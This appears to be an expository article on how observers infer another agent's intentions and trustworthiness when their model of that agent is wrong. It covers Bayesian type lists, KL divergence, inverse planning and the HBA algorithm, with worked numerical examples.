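# Inferring other agents' intentions and trustworthiness with a wrong model of them

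## What inferring another agent's intentions involves

Intention inference is the task of using another agent's behaviour to work out what it is trying to bring about. Both the observer and the observed agent may be a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. A driver at a junction faces this task, as does a negotiator considering a counter-offer or a poker player whose opponent has just raised. Each has a record of the other party's behaviour, usually short and noisy, and some idea of how goals, beliefs, habits and slips that they can't observe directly produce that behaviour.

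Game theorists, computer scientists and psychologists have all built formal versions of the task of inferring another agent's intentions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the computer science work, lists fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, among the earliest. In fictitious play, each player of a repeated game assumes that the other chooses actions with fixed probabilities, and estimates those probabilities by counting the other's past actions. The survey defines a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about some property of the other agent, which covers nearly all later approaches. Such a model is nearly always wrong in some respect, and further experience does not always correct the error.

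### From behaviour to belief

To infer another agent's intentions from its actions, an observer needs assumptions about how intentions produce actions. These assumptions make up the observer's generative model. In much of the literature, the model is a list of types, each a complete hypothesis about what another agent wants and how it chooses its actions. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as a black-box program that takes in the whole history of play and returns a probability for every available action. A type can describe an agent that learns, holds a grudge or changes tactics partway through, as long as it gives these probabilities for every history that could arise. The observer can therefore plan for situations that have not yet come up.

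Before any play, the observer gives each type a probability, the prior. The likelihood of a type is the probability it gives to the behaviour that the observer then sees. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of the type after the evidence:

P(θ | H) = L(H | θ) × P(θ) ÷ Σ [ L(H | θ′) × P(θ′) ]

Here θ is one type, H is the history so far, P(θ) is the prior and L(H | θ) is the likelihood. The sum runs over every type θ′ on the list, so that the posteriors add up to one. The likelihood is usually calculated by multiplying together, for each round, the probability of the observed action under θ given the actions in earlier rounds.

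Barnby, Dayan and Bell's 2022 review *Formalising social representation to explain psychiatric symptoms* illustrates the rule with a stranger who divides some money between himself and another person. An observer sees him make a competitive split and has to judge whether he is prosocial. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the observer starts at 70% for prosocial, and thinks that prosocial people make a competitive split 20% of the time and selfish people 80%. The posterior probability that he is prosocial is then 0.7 × 0.2 divided by (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37%. A second competitive split lowers it to about 13%.

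Bayes' rule does not supply the 20% and the 80%. They come from the behavioural model, the assumed link from a person's goals to his actions, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If the observer had thought that prosocial people split competitively half the time, the posterior after the first split would have been 59%. Two observers with the same prior can therefore watch the same act, apply the rule correctly, and disagree about whether the person is more likely than not to be prosocial.

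### Action, intention, trustworthiness

Observers can use these methods for different purposes. The least demanding is predicting an agent's next action, which requires only regularities in its behavior. For example, a player using fictitious play predicts the opponent's next action from how often the opponent has taken each action before, without inferring the opponent's goals.

To infer the intention behind an action, an observer must distinguish what the other agent meant to do from what it was seen to do. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) models this distinction in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains by defecting in any one round, although both do better if both cooperate. In the paper's version, execution noise flips each intended move with a fixed probability before it takes effect. The partner's intention is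 therefore a hidden state, and the executed move is a noisy signal of it. An agent that records only executed moves cannot represent the possibility that its partner meant to cooperate but defected by accident.

Trustworthiness is a separate matter, concerning how far one can rely on the other agent to act cooperatively or honestly. Psychologists often study it with the trust game. An investor sends part of a sum of money to a trustee, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. Barnby and colleagues describe models that track both an investor's estimate of the trustee and the investor's uncertainty about that estimate. In one experiment they review, participants played repeated trust games and also a slot machine. They gave more weight to losses caused by a person than to losses from the machine, and good first impressions persisted only in the trust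 games. People seem to make assumptions when estimating trust that they do not make about a slot machine.

An observer can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a partner who cooperates for as long as the observer does. If the observer defects, the partner may switch to defecting forever, with a probability of 10% if it is one type and 50% if it is the other. After the switch, an observer who knows how both types behave can predict every later move correctly but can never be certain which type it faces, since either could have switched. Good intentions don't guarantee reliability either, as with a well-meaning colleague who keeps missing deadlines.

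### How a model of another agent can be wrong

A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the process that really produces the observations. This is normal in applied statistics. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that all models used in social science are false, and that a moderate amount of data would usually be enough to reject any of them. Models of other agents go wrong in several ways.

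The true type may be missing from the observer's list. A type can assign any probability to any action, so there are uncountably many possible behaviours, but the list is typically finite. Albrecht and colleagues therefore have to assume that every true type is among the hypothesised ones to get their results on when beliefs become correct. A type can also be missing because the other agent responds to something the observer never thought to record. The observer can't detect either problem from the posterior, because it only ranks the candidates against each other and its values sum to one however badly they all fit. Adding a "none of the above" entry doesn't help much. The observer would need to know what probability that entry gives to the data, and Gelman and Shalizi point out that including it generally changes the posterior substantially.

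An observer can have every goal on its list right and still have the wrong noise rate, which is how often agents fail to do what they intend. Mahadew and Shock gave their agent the true rate, which is reasonable in a simulation but seldom possible outside one. In the extreme case, the observer considers a type that never errs. If the observed agent slips once, that type's likelihood falls to zero and stays there however well the type fits everything afterwards, because the likelihood is a product.

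An observer may be wrong about how rational the other agent is. A common shortcut is to assume that the agent chooses whatever best serves its goals, and to infer the goals from its choices. An observer who assumes that a weak chess player plays perfectly will mistake a blunder for a deep plan or a wish to lose. Albrecht and Stone recount that designers of game-playing programs noticed early on that real players have biases and limited powers of calculation, and that a program that accounted for those limits could do better than one designed for a flawless opponent.

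An observer's model may hold another agent fixed while that agent changes. Suppose a partner is randomly assigned one of two types in each round, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. An observer considers both types but assumes the partner always has the same one. Albrecht and colleagues note that once both moves have appeared, each type has a likelihood of zero and the usual form of Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The observer has listed the correct types, so the failure comes from assuming that the partner's type is fixed. A subtler form of this error occurs when two learners meet and each treats the other as stationary. Mahadew and Shock describe this as a misspecification that compounds as the two adapt to each other.

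Finally, the observer may overlook its own influence on the other agent. Albrecht and Stone report that most methods for recognising another agent's plan assume the agent does not know it is being watched. An agent that does know may act to mislead the observer. Even an agent that does not intend to deceive may be responding to the observer's last action, and an observer that forgets this will mistake the response for a sign of the agent's character.

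### Where belief goes when every hypothesis is false

What does Bayes' rule do with a model like that? The answer needs a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Liang's lecture text *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines, for a true distribution p and a hypothesis q, as

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) ÷ q(x) )

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. With only two possible observations, such as defect and cooperate, it reduces to

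D(p‖q) = p × ln( p ÷ q ) + (1 − p) × ln( (1 − p) ÷ (1 − q) )

where p is now the true rate of defection and q the rate under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero when hypothesis and truth agree and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that actually happens. It also punishes overconfidence more than vagueness: a hypothesis that makes an event very rare pays dearly each time the event occurs.

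*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives the central result on where the posterior ends up when none of the hypotheses has to be true. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, then under certain regularity conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the least Kullback-Leibler divergence from that distribution, even if every hypothesis is false.

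Esponda and Pouzo sketch the reason in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). When two hypotheses, q and r, are compared, each new observation adds to the log posterior odds of q against r the log of the probability q gave that observation divided by the probability r gave it. By the law of large numbers, the average of these additions converges to D(p‖r) − D(p‖q). If q is closer than r to the true distribution p, this average is positive and the odds in favour of q grow without limit. The prior adds only a fixed amount at the start, so the observations eventually outweigh any finite advantage it gives r.

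Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a modern version that requires the data to be independent and identically distributed. The smallest divergence must also be finite, so at least one hypothesis has to allow for everything that happens (the partner who switched between always-A and always-B broke this condition). The prior must put enough weight near the closest hypothesis, and the model must not be too complex for the amount of data. With a finite list of types, giving every type some prior probability is enough to meet these last two conditions.

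Bayesian updating strongly favours the closest hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi give the posterior weight of a hypothesis as roughly its prior weight times exp(−n × (d − d\*)), where n is the number of observations, d is the hypothesis's divergence per observation and d\* is the smallest divergence among the hypotheses considered. Even a slightly worse hypothesis therefore loses weight exponentially as observations accumulate. They add that the hypothesis closest in this sense may still get the quantities of interest wrong, and may not even predict best by other standards. They judge the harm from misspecification to range from "non-existent to profound", depending on the case.

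The independence assumption fits a social partner poorly, because a partner's moves generally respond to earlier ones. Gelman and Shalizi's version relaxes the assumption by replacing the divergence of a single draw with a long-run divergence rate. The harder problem is that the observer's own actions help produce the data. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto show in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) that the closest hypothesis can then change with what the observer does. Sixty years after Berk's result, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) still describes it as central to the economics of learning, for the case where the learner doesn't influence the data.

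### A friendly partner who slips

An invented example shows how the theorem can affect a judgement of character. An observer plays a long series of rounds with a partner and assumes the partner is one of two types. The friendly type means to cooperate but defects by accident in 5% of rounds. The hostile type defects in 50%. The real partner always means to cooperate but defects by accident in 25% of rounds, independently each time and regardless of what the observer does. The observer's friendly type therefore has the partner's goal but too low a rate of accidental defection.

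The divergence of the friendly type from the truth is 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.05) + 0.75 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.225. The same formula gives about 0.131 for the hostile type. Because the hostile type is closer to the truth, the observer's log-odds shift towards it by an average of 0.094 per round, or about 4.7 over 50 rounds. An observer who began with even odds will then typically hold odds of about 110 to 1 that the partner is hostile, even though the partner never meant any harm.

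Each defection multiplies the odds of "hostile" by ten, because defection is ten times as probable if the partner is hostile. Each cooperative move cuts those odds only to a little over half. It therefore takes between three and four cooperative moves to cancel one defection, and this partner makes only three per defection on average. The increases and decreases would cancel at a slip rate of about 21.8%.

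| True slip rate | Divergence of "friendly" | Divergence of "hostile" | Typical odds after 50 rounds, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.070 | 0.270 | about 22,000 to 1 for friendly |
| 20% | 0.140 | 0.193 | about 14 to 1 for friendly |
| 25% | 0.225 | 0.131 | about 110 to 1 for hostile |
| 30% | 0.324 | 0.082 | about 175,000 to 1 for hostile |

Raising the partner's clumsiness from 20% to 25% changes the conclusion from fairly confident that the partner has no bad intentions to confident that it does, even though its intentions are the same in every row. At the balance point, the two types tie, and the log-odds wander with no tendency toward either. Berk showed that the posterior need not converge in cases like this.

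When the other agent defects in 25% of rounds, the hostile type fits better than the friendly type, even though the hostile type's predicted rate of 50% is off by 25 percentage points and the friendly type's 5% is off by only 20. Defections are very rare under the friendly type, so each one counts heavily against it.

Individual runs can also differ a good deal from the typical one by luck. In 50 rounds this partner will defect 12 or 13 times on average, but in roughly a quarter of runs it will defect ten times or fewer, which leaves the friendly type ahead. After 500 rounds about 4% of observers would still favour the friendly type, and after 1,000 rounds fewer than 1% would. Longer observation makes things worse, because the observer should doubt both hypotheses and the evidence steadily removes that doubt. A prior that strongly favours the friendly type only delays this. An observer who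 started at 99 to 1 for friendly would typically reach even odds after about 49 rounds, and the odds would keep moving in the same direction.

A false model does not always lead the observer to the wrong answer. If the observer's model had the friendly type slipping in 20% of rounds instead of 5%, it would still be false, but the divergence of "friendly" would fall to about 0.007 and belief would settle on the right answer. The observer goes wrong when the error is large enough, and in the right place, to put the wrong label nearest to the data.

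The updating rule also contributes to the failure. A belief held steady at five-ninths friendly and four-ninths hostile would predict defection in exactly 25% of rounds, but under Bayes' rule the belief does not stay there. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) considers a similar case, in which an agent treats diet and sleep as independent causes of health when they are in fact correlated. A weighted mixture of the agent's false hypotheses reproduces the truth, and an agent with a suitable non-Bayesian rule learns it where a Bayesian agent fails. Such a rule would improve forecasts of the partner's next move, although an observer who merely counted defections would also arrive at 25% without learning anything about the partner's intentions. The rule would be less useful for judging those intentions, because the observer would always assign a four-ninths probability to the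 clumsy partner being hostile.

The four main approaches to the inference are working back from the assumption that the other agent plans sensibly, weighing a list of types, active inference, and judging by past conduct or learned patterns. In active inference, an agent perceives by fitting a generative model and acts both to get what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. How far any of these approaches can be relied on depends on the answers to five questions. Can the model include others' true behaviour? Does predicting behaviour reveal the intention behind it? Was a harmful act a mistake or a hostile choice? Does further interaction correct a wrong model or confirm it? Can an agent detect that its model is wrong, and how should it act if it does?

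## Assume the other agent plans sensibly and work back to its goal

Inverse planning assumes that an agent that wants something and knows its surroundings will tend to take an efficient route to it. An observer can therefore work out what the agent would do under each possible goal, and find the goal that best explains what it did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this with vision. Computer graphics calculates an image from a scene, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning calculates actions from a goal, and understanding someone's actions means recovering the goal.

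Baker and his co-authors' central assumption is that people expect others to choose the actions that most efficiently achieve their desires, given their beliefs. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called it the principle of rationality. Infants seem to have a simple version of this expectation. In experiments that Baker and his co-authors cite, infants between six and twelve months old expected even a moving two-dimensional shape to keep taking the most efficient route to its goal after its surroundings changed.

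Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others. Bayesian theory of mind is the hypothesis that people do this by applying something close to Bayes' rule to a model of a rational planner. Engineers use nearly the same inference, called inverse reinforcement learning, to infer a reward function instead of a goal. A reward function assigns a number to each possible action or outcome, so it can express trade-offs that a single goal can't. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) say these methods assume that behaviour is optimal for some hidden reward function, apart from noise in the decisions, and then look for that function.

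### From goals to predicted actions

The observer first calculates how good each available action would be under each candidate goal. In a maze where every step has a cost, the value of a step is minus the total cost of taking it and then following the cheapest route to the goal. The softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, turns these values into probabilities:

P(a | s, g) = exp( β × Q(s, a, g) ) ÷ Σ exp( β × Q(s, a′, g) )

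Here Q(s, a, g) is the value of action a in situation s to an agent with goal g, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in that situation. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at large β it almost always takes the best action. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the values, so β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the values. The observer then applies Bayes' rule as before, using these probabilities as the likelihood of each goal. Because the softmax rule gives every action some probability, a single mistake can't permanently rule out a goal.

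Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with goal A at the left end and goal B at the right end, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. Under either goal, a step towards the goal is worth 1 more than a step away from it. An agent heading for A then steps left with probability e^β ÷ (e^β + 1), and an agent heading for B steps left with probability 1 ÷ (e^β + 1). Each step left multiplies the odds on A by e^β and each step right divides them by e^β, so only the net number of steps matters. At β = 3, a single step left makes the observer 95% confident in A. At β = 0.5, the same step makes the observer 62% confident, and it takes a net six steps left to reach 95%.

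The observer's confidence depends on how rational it assumes the agent is. If the agent's real β is 0.5 and the observer assumes 3, after three steps the observer will be at least 95% sure of one goal or the other, but it will be right only 68% of the time.

A wrong β can also change which goal the observer favours when mistakes are worse under one goal than under the other. Suppose stepping right leaves an agent heading for A 4 points worse off than stepping left, while stepping left leaves an agent heading for B 1 point worse off than stepping right. The agent steps left three times and right once. With β = 0.5, the observer treats the step right as a slip and puts 71% on A. With β = 3, an agent heading for A would be so unlikely to step right that the observer puts 94% on B. Proofs discussed later show that the observer cannot in general determine both β and the goal from behaviour alone.

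Many versions of the method infer beliefs along with goals, because someone walking towards a closed café may want coffee and think the café is open. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the value of an action depends on the situation the agent believes it is in, and the observer calculates a joint posterior over goals and beliefs. The predictions can also come from different planners. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) builds an observer from standard planning software and a Boltzmann rule. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot uses a language model to predict what its human partner would do under each candidate goal, and compares the predictions with what the partner did.

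### Watching dots in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The researchers told them the dot was an intelligent alien. Each animation paused partway so that participants could rate how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the path, the position of one goal and whether a wall in the middle had a gap. When the dot went round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to goal B, participants rated B less likely than when the dot took the same path round a solid wall.

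In the second experiment, 16 new participants saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw one to four complete paths and judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point.

The researchers compared four accounts of the alien. In the first three, it has one fixed goal, a goal that can change on the way, or a final goal with a possible stop before it. The fourth is a rule of thumb that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives each account's cross-validated correlation with participants' average judgements.

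| Assumption about the alien | Present goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Final goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most recent heading | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column gives only limited support to inverse planning, because the rule of thumb does almost as well as the best planning model. The two make similar predictions on most paths. They differ when the latest steps fit two goals equally well but the whole path favours one, and in those cases participants used the whole path. The third experiment separates the accounts much more clearly, because predicting a route from a new starting point requires some idea of the alien's goal. All these correlations measure agreement with people's judgements, which need not be correct, and the samples were small.

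In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5, while the model with changing goals fitted best at β = 2.0. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a lower β, which makes the alien's actions more random. An observer whose list of possible goals is too short can make the same mistake about a real agent, for example by treating a person's detour for an unmentioned errand as random movement.

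### Agents that make mistakes

In the softmax model, an agent knows the value of every action but sometimes fails to pick the best one. People also make mistakes before they choose an action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which the agent can err at three stages. It may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, using an imperfect search, and replans when the plan runs out. It may also carry out an action it didn't plan. The observer infers the original goal while allowing for all three kinds of error.

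Their first experiment used a maze in which an agent collects one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, using keys that each work once. In one example, the agent uses a key on the first door on the way to the red gem, without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. Participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The model with limited planning made the same inference. The softmax model instead shifted probability to the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach. It assumes that the agent has planned fully, so it treats an act that puts the red gem out of reach as evidence that the agent doesn't want it.

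In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it built "paer", participants concluded that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax model gave higher probability to words such as "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across all the animations, the richer model's inferences correlated with participants' at 0.87 in the maze (18 participants after exclusions) and 0.86 with the blocks (27 participants). Both correlations were higher than those of any alternative tested.

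The simpler model did slightly better than the full model on maze animations that contained only slips of action. It also did well on planning mistakes with the blocks, probably because the agent corrected them within a move or two, so they looked like slips. The full model is worth its extra complexity mainly when a mistake lasts or can't be undone. The softmax model's best-fitting rationality parameter was 0.125 in the maze and 2.0 with the blocks, though the penalty per action was the same in both. An observer therefore can't safely apply an estimate of people's rationality from one task to another.

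Later work models limits in other parts of the mind. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which concerns robots that learn tasks from a few demonstrations, uses one Boltzmann rule for the demonstrator's choice of strategy and another for how well the demonstrator carries it out. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents that behave sensibly given what their limited memory retains. Banerjee and colleagues consider drivers who plan well but overlook some objects. A simulated driver with a strong tendency to overlook ice will drive over it and risk sliding into a parked car. An observer who assumes the driver is paying full attention could wrongly conclude that the driver doesn't mind crashing.

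Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 such drivers, with 125 journeys each, and tried to recover their biases from the routes. They recovered a bias about traffic cones fairly well but a bias about parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that planning usually makes the driver attend to parked cars whatever the bias. The simulated drivers followed the model that the researchers fitted to them. Human drivers may not, which could make their biases harder to recover.

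### Social goals and social costs

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to settings with several agents, where one agent's goal may be to help another up a hill or to stop it from getting there. The calculation has the same form, but the observer has to know what the second agent is trying to do before it can tell whether the first agent's action helps.

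People also weigh social discomfort, which a standard model leaves out. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 participants, who read short stories about two people and judged what they wanted, what obstacles they faced or how close they were. Readers infer that two colleagues who bite from the same burrito badly wanted it, because sharing saliva with a colleague is uncomfortable, and that a couple who decline to share didn't much want it. The researchers added a penalty for discomfort that shrinks as a relationship becomes more intimate. For judgements of desire and physical effort about food, the model's predictions correlated with average judgements at 0.991, close to the maximum that the consistency of the data allowed. A standard model without the penalty gave nearly the same answer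 whatever the relationship. The reported fits include one extension that the team added after seeing the data.

An action is informative only in comparison with what the agent could have done instead. In a laboratory maze those alternatives are given, but in ordinary life the observer has to work them out. In the same experiments, Chen and colleagues had a language model propose the alternatives and score each for effort and discomfort, then ran the Bayesian calculation on the result. If the list leaves out the option the agent had in mind, the inference can go wrong even when the scores and β are correct.

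People also seem to use inverse planning to decide whether another agent is worth watching. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), players had to find which of several wizards held an amulet they needed. They could search for themselves or use turns to watch an expert who knew the right wizard. When the expert might have been heading for any of three treasure chests, a model that inferred the expert's goal and accounted for the turns used by watching predicted how long people watched, with a correlation of 0.91. The correlation fell to 0.67 for a version that didn't infer goals and to 0.41 for one that ignored the turns used.

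### The case for the assumption

People who use inverse planning don't think that humans are perfectly rational, but its defenders argue that assuming rationality lets an observer make predictions from a short record that it could not make otherwise. A method that learns which actions people take in which situations needs many examples, and Banerjee and colleagues note that it works best when new situations resemble the old ones. An inverse planner calculates the probability of each action from the goal and the layout of the situation, so it can begin to judge an agent from the agent's first move.

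With so little data, the prior matters a lot, especially in social settings. Chambon, Domenech and colleagues (2011), in *What Are They Up To?*, showed people incomplete films of hand movements and varied the length of the film and how often each intention occurred. Participants relied more on their prior expectations when judging whether a player meant to cooperate or defect than when identifying a simple movement such as lifting an object. Someone judging whether a player means to defect may therefore rely more on the player's reputation than on the latest move.

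The approach also works in new circumstances. If a road closes, the agent's goal stays the same and the observer can recalculate the route. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) already used the method to predict actions in unfamiliar situations and under changed constraints. In the more recent relationship experiments, Chen and colleagues used only the stories about food to estimate how much weight people give to desire, effort and discomfort. For stories about sharing towels, beds and secrets, the model predicted judgements at 0.977 with those weights, compared with 0.988 with weights fitted to these stories directly.

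Finally, the assumption is explicit, so a researcher can find the part that fails and replace it. The locked-away gem pointed to the assumption of unlimited planning, and the shared burrito to a missing cost. In both cases the researchers changed the model of the agent but kept Bayes' rule. An observer can also compare how well several such models explain the behaviour. Baker and colleagues did this with four models of the alien, and in each experiment the model that best explained the alien's movements also best matched people's judgements.

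## List the possible types of agent and weigh them by their actions

An observer can write down several complete descriptions of how another agent might behave and see which of them best predicts what the agent does. Albrecht and colleagues call this the type-based method. The observer doesn't have to assume that the agent plans sensibly, because the descriptions can include behavior that isn't sensible.

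The idea goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1967 wanted to analyse games in which the players don't know each other's payoffs. He gave each player a type, meaning everything relevant that only that player knows, and assumed that the types are drawn at random from a distribution all the players know. The players are then much like card players, who know the deck but can't see each other's hands. Some game theorists objected to the assumption that all players know the distribution.

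An artificial agent that meets a stranger has no such knowledge. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, the agent has only its own list of possible types and its own prior over them, and the others need not reason about types at all. Game theorists mostly asked whether players who learn this way reach an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, whereas an artificial agent usually just has to do well against whoever it meets.

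### What can go on the list

A type can be any program, so one list can include both rational planners and agents that act out of habit. Inverse planning is the special case in which every type is a planner and the types differ in their goals. Designers can write the types by hand, extract them from records of past behaviour or generate them automatically. For their experiments, Albrecht and colleagues evolved two kinds of type that need not be rational: decision trees that react to the opponent's last three moves, and small neural networks that choose moves at random with probabilities that depend on the last two rounds.

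Researchers have used lists of possible types in poker, in pursuit games on a grid and in simple games against people. In the games against people, the designers allowed for the person switching among several simple types, which was easier than writing one complicated type to cover everything a person might do. In the 2026 paper *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a robot working with an unfamiliar partner does something similar, treating each candidate goal as a type.

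If the right type is on the list, learning can be very fast. Suppose there are ten equally likely types, and in each round the right one gives the observed action twice the probability that any wrong one does. The probability of the right type passes 95% after eight rounds, or after fifteen if there are 1,000 types. A longer list therefore adds few observations, but planning takes more computation because the observer has to work out how every type would reply to every move.

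### Planning against the list

Albrecht and colleagues study an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, or HBA. It joins Harsanyi's types to the planning equation of the mathematician Richard Bellman, and "ad hoc" means that the agents have made no arrangements beforehand. HBA first calculates the posterior over types. It then values each of its own available actions, leaving aside changes in the surroundings, as

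V(a | H) = Σ P(θ | H) × P(b | H, θ) × [ u(a, b) + γ × max V(a′ | H, a, b) ]

Here H is the history, a is HBA's action, b is the other agent's action and u is HBA's payoff. The sum runs over every type θ and every action b. The last term is the value of the best next action a′ after a and b are added to the history, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. HBA takes the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random. The calculation includes how HBA's beliefs would change later, so an action that would reveal the other agent's type is valued more highly because of the better decisions that would follow.

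Suppose an observer is playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The observer lists two possible types of opponent: one that always defects, and a trigger type that cooperates until the observer defects and then defects forever. Because the trigger type's definition includes its reaction to a defection, the observer can plan for that reaction without ever having seen it.

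Suppose the observer plans for the current round and the next. If the partner is the trigger type, cooperating now and defecting next earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting in both rounds earns 5 + 1 = 6. If the partner always defects, the totals are 1 and 2. Cooperating now is therefore better if the probability of the trigger type is above one third. The table shows the results of 100 rounds with a partner who really is the trigger type, when the observer replans every round and doesn't know when the game will end.

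| Rounds planned | Belief in trigger type needed to cooperate | Points if belief starts at 30% | Points if belief starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never cooperates | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | above 33% | 104 | 300 |
| 3 | above 20% | 300 | 300 |

In every case the observer learns exactly which type it faces from the partner's first move. By then the observer has already moved, and if it defected, it has learned this too late.

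### Priors that outlast the evidence

Albrecht and colleagues found the same thing on a much larger scale. They compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 two-player games where each player had two actions. HBA's list always held ten types, the partner's true type and nine random ones. Some partners came from the generated types and played for 100 rounds. Others were learners that tried to estimate HBA's habits and played for 10,000 rounds.

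HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20, but in many of the games the choice of prior still significantly affected payoffs long afterwards. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the partner adapted to those moves, so the rest of the game also went differently. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because HBA could recognize a poor opening and steer play back. In other cases it increased the effect, because a short-sighted agent opened the same way whatever its prior. Both happen in the table above, where the prior matters only to the observer that plans two rounds.

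One of the priors favoured types with which HBA could expect high payoffs. It raised HBA's expected payoff with each type over the first five rounds to the tenth power, so a type worth 15 points started with about nine times the probability of a type worth 12. This prior did not depend on how common the types are, yet it consistently raised HBA's payoffs. A prior built in the same way from the partner's payoffs raised the partner's payoffs and the fairness of the outcome. Favouring a random half of the types had no consistent effect. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that the first two priors work like optimism. On their account, HBA starts by playing as if it had a good partner, which gets the most out of the partner if that is true, and quickly revises its beliefs if it isn't.

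The most profitable prior may therefore poorly reflect what the observer has reason to believe. Someone who wants to know whether a stranger is trustworthy, rather than how best to start a game with him, shouldn't use it. The experiments also always included the true type among those HBA considered, so they can't show how the choice of prior affects results when that type is missing.

### Adding the evidence instead of multiplying it

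The usual likelihood of a type is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each observed action. Albrecht and colleagues call the resulting posterior the product posterior. If the partner's type is fixed and on the list, the product posterior's predictions eventually become correct. It fails for the partner described earlier, who is randomly an always-A or an always-B player in each round, because both types soon have a likelihood of zero.

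The sum posterior adds the probabilities instead:

L(H | θ) = Σ P(aₜ | Hₜ, θ)

where aₜ is the partner's action in round t and Hₜ is the history before it. With the switching partner, always-A now scores one point for every A and always-B one for every B. If the partner is each type half the time, belief settles on one half for each, which is right.

The sum posterior can give the wrong probabilities even for a partner who never changes. Suppose the partner always plays A, and the observer lists an always-A type and a type that picks A or B by tossing a fair coin. In each round the always-A type scores 1 and the coin-tosser scores 0.5. From even priors, the posterior is therefore 2/3 and 1/3 however many rounds they play, when the correct probabilities are 1 and 0. The product posterior would put the coin-tosser below 0.1% after ten rounds.

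Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior finds the true mix of types if, in the long run, the types stop choosing at random and no two ever choose the same action. They advise designers to avoid lists of similar types, which also waste computing time. The condition is hard to meet when judging intentions, because a friendly partner sometimes slips and a hostile one sometimes cooperates, so both types produce cooperative and uncooperative actions.

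The clumsy but friendly partner from the first example defects in 25% of rounds, while the friendly type defects in 5% and the hostile type in 50%. The product posterior becomes nearly certain that he is hostile, whereas the sum posterior settles on 59% friendly. The sum posterior avoids the confident error because it hardly distinguishes between partners at all. It would settle on 64% friendly for a partner who matched the friendly type exactly, and on 50% for one who matched the hostile type exactly.

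When there are several partners, their types may be linked. If one of two partners is always an A-player when the other is a B-player, the sum posterior still treats them separately and gives each of the four pairings 25%, including the two that never occur. A correlated posterior scores whole combinations and gets this right under the same conditions on the types, but it has many more entries to track. With ten types and three partners, there are 1,000 combinations, compared with 30 separate entries. To choose among these rules, the observer has to know whether types change and whether they are linked, and it can be wrong about that too.

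### Types that include beliefs about the observer

So far a type has been a program whose contents don't matter. But a negotiator may want to know what the other side believes, including what it believes about her. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) includes such beliefs in the type.

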